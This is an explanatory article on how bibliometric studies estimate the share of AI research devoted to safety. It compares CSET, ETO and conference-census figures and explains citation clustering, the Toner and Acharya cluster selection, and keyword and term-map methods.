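# Bibliometric mapping of research published under the AI safety label

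## What is being counted

Bibliometrics measures research through publication records, such as titles, abstracts, authors and citations. Since about 2020, several groups have used it to estimate how much research on artificial intelligence (AI) is about AI safety. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) describes AI safety research as work "to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems".

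Estimates of safety's share of AI research vary widely. Toner and Acharya, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded in February 2022 that safety may make up less than 1 percent of AI research. *The state of global AI safety research*, published by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) in April 2024, put the share at 2 percent, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at about 2 percent a year later. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 census of three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), reports that 8.3 percent of the papers accepted in 2026 were about safety, excluding NeurIPS, which had not yet met.

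Growth explains some of this gap, since the same census gives only 0.7 percent for 2021. But growth cannot explain the totals. ETO's 2 percent represents about 45,000 articles over six years, while the census includes 2,328 papers over eight. The highest share comes with the smallest number of papers, so the three groups cannot have been counting the same thing.

### A field without a register

In many fields, a person counting papers can rely on authors' own judgement of which papers belong. On arXiv, a large repository of preprints, authors tag their papers with subjects such as robotics or computer vision, and editors correct the tags. ETO's *Documentation* describes how ETO uses those tags to recognise robotics papers elsewhere. ETO points out that AI safety, by contrast, has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no widely accepted standard for what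 belongs in the field.

The candidates for an official boundary are either too wide or too narrow. *AI CV top conference paper distribution* (2026), a tally on a personal website, includes an official conference area that combines "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend.) By contrast, ETO excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning from safety.

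The new Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, has a narrower scope. According to *The Alignment Journal organization, personnel and scope*, its editors want principled, mostly theoretical work that bears on aligning a superintelligent AI with human values. They decline benchmark papers, as well as attack and defence results that do not engage with theory, and for now they are unlikely to review work on governance. A count of the journal's articles would therefore miss much of what ETO calls safety.

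Anyone counting AI safety papers must first define the field, and definitions differ. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, defined it as research on techniques for building AI that benefits humans. ETO counts papers that focus on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. The think tank IAPS, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, included only work on developing systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks".

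ETO uses a broad definition of AI safety that covers work on any unintended or harmful behaviour of AI, including explainability and bias. IAPS uses a narrow definition that covers only work on advanced AI systems, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) or large-scale harm. Other studies draw the boundary differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares safety papers with ethics papers as separate groups, whereas ETO counts work on undesired bias as safety research.

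### Label, topic and motive

Even with a definition of safety, "safety research" can mean papers whose authors call them safety research, papers on a topic that somebody, not necessarily the author, considers a safety topic, or papers whose authors did the work because they wanted AI to be safer. Papers often fit all three meanings, as does "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper in which AI researchers set out to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems. Other papers fit only one or two, so whether they are counted depends on which meaning is used.

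Consider *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine learning system gets it wrong. The paper gives a cheap recipe for making one, the fast gradient sign method. To an image $x$ the attacker adds the small change

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

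Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $J$ is the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction for each pixel and drops the gradient's size, and $\epsilon$ sets how far each pixel moves. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference. In one of the paper's tests, a neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Goodfellow and his co-authors took the success of such a simple method as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

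A count by label will miss the paper because the word "safety" appears in neither its title nor its abstract. It would probably be included in a count by topic, since ETO's rules list research on adversarial inputs among the things that ordinarily qualify, and Toner and Acharya present the paper as one of the two founding works of its area. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which has the word in its title, gives the method its own subsection. The title and abstract don't show whether the paper was motivated by worry about dangerous AI or by curiosity about why classifiers fail.

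The decision to include this paper affects more than one entry. It had more than 6,000 citations by early 2022, and anyone who includes it because of its topic also has to include the later papers on attacks and defences.

Competing labels also make counting by label less reliable. Toner and Acharya mention trustworthy AI, responsible AI, beneficial AI, friendly AI and ethical AI, and remark that the list seems to grow every year. Two papers on the same problem can carry different labels because of their authors' habits or the venue's preferences. A rise in papers that use the term "AI safety" may therefore reflect a change in vocabulary as well as in what people work on.

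Research can be relevant to AI safety without being motivated by it, and the reverse also happens. Toner and Acharya included research on robots that learn from people because it bears on the difficulty of telling a machine what one wants, but they noted that much of it seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader who objected to the journal's name described the opposite case, writing that a lot of foundational work is done in the hope that it will eventually help with alignment but "definitely isn't about alignment".

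Which sense to use depends on what the number is for. Counting by topic suits an estimate of how much published knowledge could help make AI systems safer, regardless of why the research was done. An estimate of how many researchers are trying to prevent a disaster has to count by motive, which is hard to infer from publication records because they show an employer and sometimes a funder, both weak clues. The estimates from CSET, ETO and the 2026 census are chiefly counts by topic.

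### The main topics

Robustness research deals with AI systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances. In a standard example, someone puts a few innocuous-looking stickers on a stop sign, and a machine learning system misclassifies it as a speed limit sign. A model can also fail without deliberate interference when users put it in a setting unlike the one it was trained in, which researchers call being "out of distribution".

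Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of machine learning models understandable to people. Anyone can inspect a neural network, but they will see only rows of numbers. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced a way to see what happens deep inside convolutional networks, the type of neural network then becoming dominant in image recognition. Their paper became the most cited in the interpretability research that Toner and Acharya identified. Some writers use "explainability" to mean the same thing as interpretability. Others distinguish the two, and a study that does so may count only one as safety.

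In reward learning, a system learns its objective instead of receiving a fixed one from its designers. The best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes behaviour and infers the goals that could have produced it. For instance, a program might watch a skilled driver and work out how the driver trades speed against distance from other cars. This matters for safety because the goals people write down are often crude substitutes for what they want.

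Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. This category includes *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of an AI vastly smarter than humans. It would also include an experiment that tests whether a language model can help a user make a biological weapon.

These topics can overlap because robustness, interpretability and reward learning are kinds of technical problem, while catastrophic risk is a kind of consequence. For example, a method for detecting deception by reading a model's internal states is interpretability research, and it may well be research on catastrophic risk too. If a study allows each paper only one category, the size of the catastrophic-risk category will depend on how the study assigns papers that fit more than one. The topics also do not cover the whole field, and Toner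 and Acharya say the same about the three technical topics they chose.

### Corpus, marking and error

A study's corpus is the set of publications it counts from. ETO draws on more than 280 million scholarly articles from every discipline. The corpus of *Whose Safety?* holds 69,290 papers from ten conferences, about three quarters of them machine learning papers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) also looked outside academic publishing, gathering 28,252 items from the discussion forum LessWrong and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. These counts show how much writing a conference-only corpus misses, however well the study defines AI safety. The forty-to-one ratio doesn't measure where alignment work appears, because LessWrong's posts cover many subjects besides AI.

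Within a corpus, researchers have four main ways of marking a paper as safety research:

- A citation cluster is a group of papers that an algorithm puts together because they cite one another unusually often, and the researcher then judges the group by its contents.
- A keyword search marks a paper when its title, abstract or other text contains one of a list of seed terms, such as "reward learning".
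- A trained classifier is a statistical model that picks up the distinction from example papers and labelling rules, and then applies it to the rest of the corpus.
- A language model can do the same job from written instructions, reading each title and abstract and returning a category.

All of these make mistakes, and two fractions describe them. Precision is the fraction of marked papers that really meet the definition. Recall is the fraction of papers meeting the definition that the method finds. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 papers contains 200 that meet the definition, and a method marks 250, of which 160 are correct. Its precision is 160/250, or 64 percent, and its recall is 160/200, or 80 percent. Anyone who knows both can correct the total:

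$$\text{true number} = \text{number marked} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

In the example, this gives 250 × 0.64 / 0.80 = 200. When precision and recall are equal, the number of wrongly marked papers equals the number of missed ones, so the total is right even if many individual papers are wrong. This helps with estimating the size of the field, but not with finding out who works in it or on what. The correction assumes that the method's error rates are the same across the whole corpus as in the sample used to check it.

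Both fractions depend on how AI safety is defined. ETO warns that people with a more specific understanding of safety may have a different body of research in mind. A reader who cares only about superintelligence, for example, will find many papers in ETO's data that look like false positives. Most of them are correctly included by ETO's definition, so a better classifier would not settle the disagreement.

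The last quantity is the safety share, which is the number of papers counted as safety research divided by the number of all papers in some comparison set. The choice of comparison set can matter as much as how papers are marked as safety research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported ETO's finding of 2 percent for AI research overall, together with a figure of 5 percent for papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021. Toner and Acharya estimated a share of under 1 percent by comparing about 15,000 safety papers with more than 1.9 million papers from all kinds of AI research, many of them published outside the leading conferences. The 2026 census found a share of 8.3 percent, or 999 of 11,979 papers, all from ICLR and ICML.

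## Finding safety research through citation clusters

Toner and Acharya based their estimate of under 1 percent on the Map of Science, CSET's existing database of citation clusters covering the scientific literature. They looked for clusters where safety research was concentrated and counted the papers in them, rather than searching for individual safety papers. The total therefore depends on both how the algorithm forms clusters and which clusters the two researchers judged to be about safety.

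### From citations to clusters

Clustering starts from a citation graph, a network in which each paper is a point and a link joins two papers if one cites the other. Waltman and van Eck (2012), in *A new methodology for constructing a publication-level classification system of science*, developed the approach that CSET later built on. They ignored citation direction and counted only direct links, which kept the number of linked pairs among millions of papers small enough for a computer to handle.

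Papers can also be linked indirectly, either by co-citation, when a third paper cites both, or by bibliographic coupling, when both cite the same earlier paper. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) reports a 2017 test in which Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack, who later helped CSET build its map, found direct citation more accurate than either indirect method.

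Citation habits differ between fields. Cell biologists, for instance, may have far more citation links per paper than mathematicians, and an algorithm that counted every link equally would give biology too much weight. Waltman and van Eck corrected for this by dividing each link by the paper's total number of links:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if papers $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they aren't, and the sum counts all of paper $i$'s links. Each link has a weight of 1/50 for a paper with 50 links and 1/5 for a paper with five.

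The algorithm then needs a score for comparing one way of grouping the papers with another. This score is the quality function. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, give a simple example, the Constant Potts Model:

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2} \right]$$

For each cluster $c$, $e_c$ is the number of links inside it and $n_c$ is the number of papers, so the fraction is the number of possible pairs. Each link inside a cluster adds one point to the score, and each pair of papers in the same cluster subtracts $\gamma$ points. If $\gamma$ were zero, putting all of science into one cluster would give the highest score.

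The number $\gamma$ is the resolution parameter. Its effect is easiest to see when two clusters might merge. Suppose they have $n_1$ and $n_2$ papers, with $e_{12}$ links between them. The merger adds $e_{12}$ points and costs $\gamma n_1 n_2$, so it raises the score only if

$$\frac{e_{12}}{n_1 n_2} > \gamma$$

Raising the resolution parameter $\gamma$ produces more and smaller clusters, because two clusters then need more links between them to merge. For example, clusters of 100 and 50 papers have 5,000 possible pairs between them. They merge if they share more than 50 links when $\gamma$ is 0.01, but they need more than 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.02. Waltman and van Eck did not claim that their own settings were optimal, and they advised choosing settings to suit the purpose. Whether research on adversarial examples and research on poisoned training data form one cluster or two therefore depends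 partly on the settings the mapmaker chooses.

An older and more popular quality function, modularity, compares the number of links in a cluster with the number expected by chance, given how many links its papers have in total. Its resolution parameter multiplies the expected number, so a higher value again produces more clusters. Traag and colleagues point out that modularity can hide small clusters inside larger ones, which could matter for a field as small as AI safety. The Constant Potts Model avoids this problem.

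Traag and colleagues introduced the Leiden algorithm, which improves a grouping step by step because no computer can check every possible grouping of millions of papers. Each paper starts as its own cluster. The algorithm moves individual papers to other clusters when doing so raises the score, then checks whether any resulting cluster should split into smaller parts. It then treats each part as a single point and repeats the process on this smaller network.

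The splitting step fixes a fault in an earlier method, the Louvain algorithm. Sometimes only one paper connects two halves of a cluster. If Louvain moves that paper to another cluster, the halves can stay grouped together with no link between them. In tests, Traag and colleagues found that up to 16 percent of Louvain's clusters were disconnected and up to 25 percent were badly connected. They proved that Leiden's clusters are always connected.

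All these methods assign each paper to exactly one cluster. Each move transfers a paper from one cluster to another, and neither quality function allows partial membership. Cluster sizes can therefore be added up without counting a paper twice, but a paper that belongs to two subjects is counted under only one. For example, a paper on robots that learn their goals through deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial, error and reward) could reasonably go with reward learning or with reinforcement learning in general, and its citations determine which.

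### How CSET built the Map

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes how CSET made the clusters. CSET merged four large publication databases, one of them Chinese, and removed duplicates. It then took the roughly 55 million articles that had at least one reference and at least one citation, connected them by direct citations into a network of 1.4 billion links, and ran the Leiden algorithm on that network.

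They wanted clusters of several hundred papers and tried 20 starting values for the resolution parameter before settling on $1.615 \times 10^{-4}$. After deleting clusters with fewer than 50 articles, they had 126,915. They assigned the articles from the deleted clusters, along with others that they had left out of the first round, to whichever remaining cluster shared the most links with them. The finished Map contained 104.9 million articles. (Of 9 million articles assigned in a last round, they write that these went "to multiple RCs", or research clusters, which leaves it unclear whether any single article went into more than one.)

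Rahkovsky and colleagues at CSET probably did not mean the standard modularity formula when they called their algorithm "modularity-maximizing". That formula's resolution is usually 1, and their value, which is thousands of times smaller, would tend to produce enormous clusters. Their value is much closer to the $5 \times 10^{-5}$ that Waltman and van Eck used with weighted links and a quality function of the Constant Potts type, which gave them research areas averaging 422 papers. Waltman and van Eck regarded that function as a variant of modularity, so Rahkovsky's team may have used the word in the same loose sense.

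The team checked how well clusters represent topics by using review articles, which usually cover one coherent subject. On average, only 24.3 percent of a review's references fell in the same cluster as the review. Some of the other references must be background or method papers that belong in other clusters, but the figure still suggests that literature on one subject often spreads over several clusters.

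The team also checked how much the clusters depended on chance, since different runs of the algorithm give different clusters. The overall quality of the grouping hardly changed between runs, but the AI clusters were less stable. When the team used maps made with different random seeds to forecast which clusters would grow fastest, the accuracy score stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 across all clusters but ranged from 0.08 to 0.43 for AI clusters. The team attributed this mainly to changes in which papers the AI clusters contained. With another run, Toner and Acharya might have had a somewhat different set of clusters to choose from.

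### From seed terms to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya based their view of the field on three overview documents: a 2018 post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, a list of example topics for a fellowship from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 literature review by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter. They used these documents and the papers cited in them to choose three topics (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) and draw up a list of seed terms. The robustness terms included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". The interpretability terms were "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". The reward learning terms included "imitation learning" and "wireheading", which refers to an AI system interfering with its own reward signal. They also added three general terms, including "AI alignment".

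They deliberately left out "distributional shift", a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. DeepMind's post lists it as a source of robustness problems, along with adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. But researchers use the phrase across many areas of machine learning, so as a seed term it would have brought in clusters with little connection to safety. However, their own definition of robustness covers failures in unfamiliar settings, and without this seed term, a cluster devoted to that problem could enter their list only if enough of its papers used another one.

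Some of the terms they kept were also broad. Clusters about spelling correction reached their first list, probably because "error correction" was a seed term.

In each of the 42 clusters on that first list, at least 5 percent of the papers contained a seed term and at least 50 percent were AI papers. According to *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*, CSET identified AI papers by training a language model on arXiv papers tagged as AI, machine learning or multi-agent systems, then applying the model to English-language papers from 2010 onwards. Rahkovsky and colleagues treated older English-language papers as not being about AI, so a cluster with many early papers could miss the 50 percent threshold regardless of its subject. A cluster on AI risks and futures did miss the threshold, and Toner and Acharya described it separately.

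They next read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from the previous five years in each of the 42 clusters: the 10 most cited, the 10 with the most citation links inside the cluster, and up to 10 review articles. Judging by the titles, many clusters were mainly about other topics, such as visual navigation or electronic health records, and excluding these left 13 clusters.

For each of these 13 clusters, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers to estimate what proportion was relevant. The samples were large enough for a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which takes at most about 96 papers per cluster. They then discarded every cluster in which less than 40 percent of papers appeared relevant, leaving eight.

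Any threshold between 28 and 56 percent would have selected the same eight clusters as the 40 percent threshold. Among the five discarded clusters, the highest estimated relevance was 28 percent, for the cluster on data visualisation and interactive tools. The lowest estimate among the eight selected clusters was 56 percent. All five discarded clusters had been candidates for interpretability. They held 2,775 papers, and the authors' estimates imply that about 530 of them were relevant.

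The earlier steps could have missed far more safety papers. Toner and Acharya did not sample the 29 clusters they rejected based on titles or the thousands that fell below the 5 percent threshold, so nobody knows how many safety papers those clusters contained.

| Area | Cluster | Main subject | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | #3735 | Creating and defending against adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
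| Robustness | #48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | #83739 | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | #9891 | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | #17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | #5424 | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
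| Reward learning | #24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% (appendix: 56%) |
| Reward learning | #78510 | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% (appendix: 59%) |

### The composition of the 15,197 papers

Together, the clusters contain 6,154 papers on robustness (40 percent of the total), 5,004 on interpretability (33 percent) and 4,039 on reward learning (27 percent).

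These sums count every paper in a cluster, including those that Toner and Acharya would not have called safety research. To estimate the relevant papers alone, one can multiply each cluster's size by its relevance. For robustness this gives

$$4{,}406 \times 0.96 + 967 \times 0.82 + 781 \times 0.79 \approx 5{,}640$$

Applying the same calculation to all three areas leaves about 12,700 papers, 84 percent of the original total. Reward learning shrinks the most because its clusters contained the largest proportion of unrelated work.

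The size of that reduction is uncertain because the brief contains two sets of estimates for reward learning. Cluster #24156, which includes most of the work on inverse reinforcement learning, is 81 percent relevant according to the main text and 56 percent according to the appendix. For the small cluster #78510, the figures are 62 and 59 percent. Toner and Acharya do not explain either difference.

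| Area | All papers | Weighted, main text | Weighted, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 (40%) | 5,640 (44%) | 5,640 (46%) |
| Interpretability | 5,004 (33%) | 4,200 (33%) | 4,200 (34%) |
| Reward learning | 4,039 (27%) | 2,896 (23%) | 2,545 (21%) |
| Total | 15,197 | 12,736 | 12,385 |

With the appendix's figures the reward learning total falls by 351 papers, or 12 percent, and 338 of those come from #24156 alone. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points when each estimate has a margin of 10. One of the numbers may be a misprint. Another possibility is that the authors judged the same sample twice under different rules, which would be easy to do in a cluster where many papers are borderline. The order of the three areas stays the same either way, and so does the list of clusters, since 56 percent is still above the threshold. (A summary of Toner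 and Acharya that Acharya wrote in May 2022 contains another slip, mentioning two reward learning clusters while still counting eight in all.)

### What the clusters were about

Most robustness research was about adversarial examples. Cluster #3735, devoted almost entirely to them, contained 72 percent of the robustness papers and 29 percent of all 15,197 papers, and the other two robustness clusters also included some work on them. The most cited robustness papers were the one by Goodfellow and his co-authors and the earlier "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014), which showed that image changes invisible to people could make a network confidently label a school bus and a fluffy white dog as ostriches. The robustness clusters contained almost nothing from before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017.

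Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Their data can't settle this, because some of the imbalance could come from the search itself. The seed terms included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security" but nothing for distributional shift, so the search was much more likely to find clusters about attacks than about ordinary changes in the data.

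Interpretability was harder for the authors to judge. They rejected one cluster on language-processing models, which included studies of how such models represent language. Those studies help people understand how a model works, but the authors could not clearly separate them from the cluster's general research on building and testing models. They also rejected a cluster on "disentanglement", which trains models to represent real-world concepts separately. This tends to make a model easier to interpret, though researchers often pursue it for other reasons.

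Toner and Acharya had the most doubts about reward learning. A large part of this research is learning from demonstrations, also known as imitation learning, in which a robot watches a person do something and then tries to do the same. A robot that is shown how to stack cups, for example, may copy the movements without forming any idea of what the person was trying to achieve, such as saving space or keeping the cups clean. Much of the work that Toner and Acharya read was of this sort and did not seem to lead towards richer descriptions of what people want. They called their decision to include it borderline.

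That decision mattered a good deal because learning from demonstrations made up most of #5424, which alone held 56 percent of the reward learning papers. Reward learning's most cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, before the boom in deep learning, and researchers were publishing on it steadily when robustness research hardly existed. Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning might fit the idea of AI safety less well than the other two areas. All three of its clusters belonged to research on human-robot interaction. Its citations reflect the work of robotics researchers, who were studying how to teach robots long before most people worried about advanced AI.

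### Who wrote the papers

The United States published the most papers in all three areas. In robustness, American and Chinese output both grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, with the United States clearly ahead. The European Union was a close second in interpretability, where China was far behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, may have encouraged European research because it might give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though lawyers disputed whether it did. The EU was also second in reward learning, with little recent growth, while China had risen to third after its output grew between 2015 and 2019.

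Rahkovsky and colleagues report countries' shares of articles in some similar clusters from a 2020 version of the Map. American authors contributed to 36 percent of the articles on adversarial neural networks, Chinese authors to 24 percent and EU authors to 15 percent. The shares in interpretable machine learning were 32 percent for the United States, 9 percent for China and 32 percent for the EU. In imitation learning they were 44, 9 and 22 percent, respectively. These figures match the pattern in the brief but don't confirm it independently, because both come from the same underlying data. Nearly 39 percent of articles in the whole Map had no recorded country, and a paper with authors in several countries counted fully for each.

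It is plausible that the law explains Europe's strength in interpretability, but the publication counts don't test this. One could check whether European papers cite the law or describe explanation as a legal requirement.

### The estimate of under 1 percent

The 1.9 million papers with which Toner and Acharya compared their 15,197 came from nearly 2,000 clusters, in each of which more than half of the papers were about AI. The division is simple:

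$$\frac{15{,}197}{1{,}900{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

Weighting the safety papers by relevance would reduce this to about 0.7 percent. But both numbers are cluster sizes, so the 1.9 million includes non-AI papers in mostly-AI clusters and excludes AI papers in clusters mainly about medicine or engineering.

The more serious problem is that the count omits safety research outside the eight clusters. A share of 1 percent would require 19,000 papers, only about 3,800 more than the study counted, or 6,300 more than the weighted total. The study says that plenty of relevant papers were probably in other clusters, and it covered only three areas of safety. Finding another 6,300 papers among nearly 2,000 AI clusters would take an average of just over three per cluster, which doesn't seem implausible. The evidence therefore supports "less than 1 percent" for clusters centred on these three topics. The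 share for safety research as a whole could well have been above 1 percent even then, and the study is right to say only that it "may" be lower.

### Papers that clusters catch and papers they lose

Clusters are good at finding papers that do not use the expected words. A cluster could pass the first test with seed terms in only 5 percent of its papers, and the other 95 percent were included because of their citations. For example, the title of the most cited interpretability paper, Zeiler and Fergus's "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", contains none of the seed terms for interpretability, but later researchers on the subject cited it so often that it was clustered with their work. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust*, a study of trustworthy AI, gives the same reason for using citation clusters.

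Relying on citations also makes the method less sensitive to changes in vocabulary. If researchers stop saying "explainable" and start saying "transparent", they will probably still cite many of the same papers. The same is true to some extent when researchers write in different languages. Toner and Acharya repeated some of their searches with Chinese translations of the seed terms and found no additional clusters. This suggested to them that Chinese researchers were either publishing in English or citing enough English-language work to join the clusters they had already found.

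The method misses safety papers when they are scattered across many clusters. If 300 papers on safe exploration were spread evenly over ten reinforcement learning clusters of 2,000 papers each, each cluster would contain 30 of them, or 1.5 percent, well below the 5 percent threshold. All 300 would be left out of the count, though together they would make a sizable cluster. Toner and Acharya expected this to happen to reward learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning.

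Scattering probably affects some kinds of safety research more than others. Researchers on adversarial examples share a few founding papers, attacks and test datasets, and they cite one another heavily. Someone who adds a safety constraint to a method for controlling drones may cite mainly other papers on drones. Cluster counts will therefore favour topics with their own research communities, which may partly explain why adversarial examples appear so dominant.

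Clusters also include papers that do not belong. Waltman and van Eck examined a cluster of 417 publications on mapping science and found a core of closely connected papers surrounded by a looser fringe, which included some papers on software quality and science policy. The safety clusters probably have similar fringes, which may account for some of the irrelevant papers that Toner and Acharya found in their samples.

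The Map excludes work without citation links. Rahkovsky and colleagues started with 237.6 million unique documents and could use fewer than half, mostly because the rest had no recorded references or citations. A forum post never enters a cluster if no paper cites it and the databases record no citations from it to papers, however much it influenced safety researchers.

### What became of the clusters

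The eight clusters no longer existed when the brief came out in February 2022. CSET had updated the Map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had selected the clusters, and new papers and citations had changed the groupings. Toner and Acharya listed the closest match for each old cluster, such as #2381 for #3735. They describe the matches as fairly similar but don't give the number of papers the old and new clusters shared.

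Later updates made even those matches obsolete. CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) describes an update in December 2023, when the Map had over 85,000 clusters. In December 2025 ETO, which now maintains the Map, introduced a new clustering method. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that citation clusters had sometimes grouped articles with "wildly different themes". The new method also uses a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and it links articles whose lists are similar even if neither cites the other.

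ETO also reduces the effects of chance by running the clustering five times and discarding a citation link if the two papers land together in fewer than three runs. After that, fewer than 1 percent of articles change clusters from one run to the next. This should make the current clusters more reliable than those available in 2021.

However, another of ETO's rules could cause problems for mapping AI safety research. To keep the clusters stable, ETO forms them only from articles at least 1,000 days old and adds newer articles afterwards. The last full clustering took place in 2025, so it excluded articles from about 2023 onwards. Most research on the safety of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was published after that cutoff, so for now it is in clusters formed from older papers, however large this literature has become.

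The current Map has over 91,000 clusters, which users can filter for AI safety. The filter returns clusters in which at least 10 percent of the articles from the past five years are about safety, a threshold that ETO says users can change. ETO labels individual articles first and then calculates each cluster's share, whereas Toner and Acharya, in their 2022 search, chose clusters first and then counted the papers inside.

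Researchers cannot extend the 2022 figures by looking up the same clusters today. ETO warns that its clusters are a snapshot and that users cannot trace them back through time. The earlier Map also drew on a large Chinese database, while the current one leaves out publications that appear only in China-based journals, so a fall in China's share between the two could come entirely from this change in coverage. In July 2026 ETO released a dataset of the current clusters with their sizes, keywords and leading papers. With it, an outside researcher could at least repeat the screening by titles and see which safety topics now have clusters of their own.

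## Keyword searches and maps of terms

A keyword search finds papers by their words instead of their citations. It takes less work than clustering, since anyone with access to a database can run one in minutes, and it can find papers that nobody has cited yet. But researchers must choose the words before seeing the papers, and that choice can largely determine what the field appears to be about.

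### From query to picture

Most keyword studies use Scopus or Web of Science, two subscription databases that record the titles, abstracts, keywords and references of journal articles and conference papers. The researcher writes a Boolean query, which joins words with operators such as AND and OR. In the query *"machine learning" AND (safe\* OR robust\*)*, the asterisk stands for any ending, so the search returns every paper whose record contains the phrase "machine learning" and at least one word beginning with "safe" or "robust", such as "safer" or "safety".

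Keyword searches usually return many irrelevant papers, so researchers screen the results. They read the titles and abstracts, and sometimes the full texts, and remove papers that fail written criteria. Screening can raise precision a great deal, but it can't recover relevant papers that the query missed. Some researchers therefore add snowball sampling, in which they start from a few important papers and follow references and citations to find others.

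Many studies then draw a map of terms with VOSviewer, a free program by Nees Jan van Eck and Ludo Waltman. The program extracts terms from the titles and abstracts, or takes the papers' keywords, and counts how many papers contain each pair of terms. Raw counts would give a poor map because a common word such as "learning" appears alongside almost everything. VOSviewer corrects for this with a measure called association strength:

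$$s_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{n_i n_j}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of papers that contain both terms, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers that contain each term. If the terms were unrelated, about $n_i n_j / N$ papers in a corpus of $N$ would contain both. Association strength is therefore proportional to the observed number of papers with both terms divided by the number expected by chance.

Suppose that in a corpus of 400 abstracts, "learning" appears in 200, "noise" in 40 and "outlier" in 20. "Learning" and "noise" appear together in 20 abstracts, and "noise" and "outlier" in 10.

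| Pair | Papers with both | Expected by chance | Association strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning, noise | 20 | 200 × 40 / 400 = 20 | 20 / (200 × 40) = 0.0025 |
| noise, outlier | 10 | 40 × 20 / 400 = 2 | 10 / (40 × 20) = 0.0125 |

"Noise" appears more often with "learning" than with "outlier", but its association strength with "outlier" is five times as high, because it appears with "learning" no more often than chance would predict.

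Van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to normalize cooccurrence data*, compared association strength with three other measures and concluded that association strength was the best choice. One of the other measures, the cosine, divides $c_{ij}$ by the square root of $n_i n_j$. In the same corpus, two unrelated words that each appear in 200 abstracts would appear together in about 100 and have a cosine of 0.5. "Noise" and "outlier" would have a cosine of only 0.35, so the cosine would place two unrelated common words closer together than two related ones.

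To turn these numbers into a picture, VOSviewer gives each term a position $x_i$ and looks for the arrangement with the smallest value of

$$V = \sum_{i<j} s_{ij} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Two strongly associated terms add a lot to this sum if they are far apart, so the program places them close together. It keeps the average distance between terms fixed, because otherwise it could make the sum zero by putting every term on the same spot. It then groups and colours the terms using a clustering method with a resolution parameter, like the methods used for the Map of Science.

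These clusters contain terms rather than papers, unlike those in the Map of Science. A paper on training robots safely might contribute "reinforcement learning" to one cluster and "trust" to another, so a cluster's size doesn't measure the share of papers about its subject.

### Terms too rare for the map

Before drawing the map, VOSviewer drops every term that appears in fewer papers than a minimum set by the user. Without this minimum, a single paper would be enough to place two rare terms side by side. If two terms appear in two papers each and share one of them, their association strength is 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25, which is 20 times that of "noise" and "outlier" in the example.

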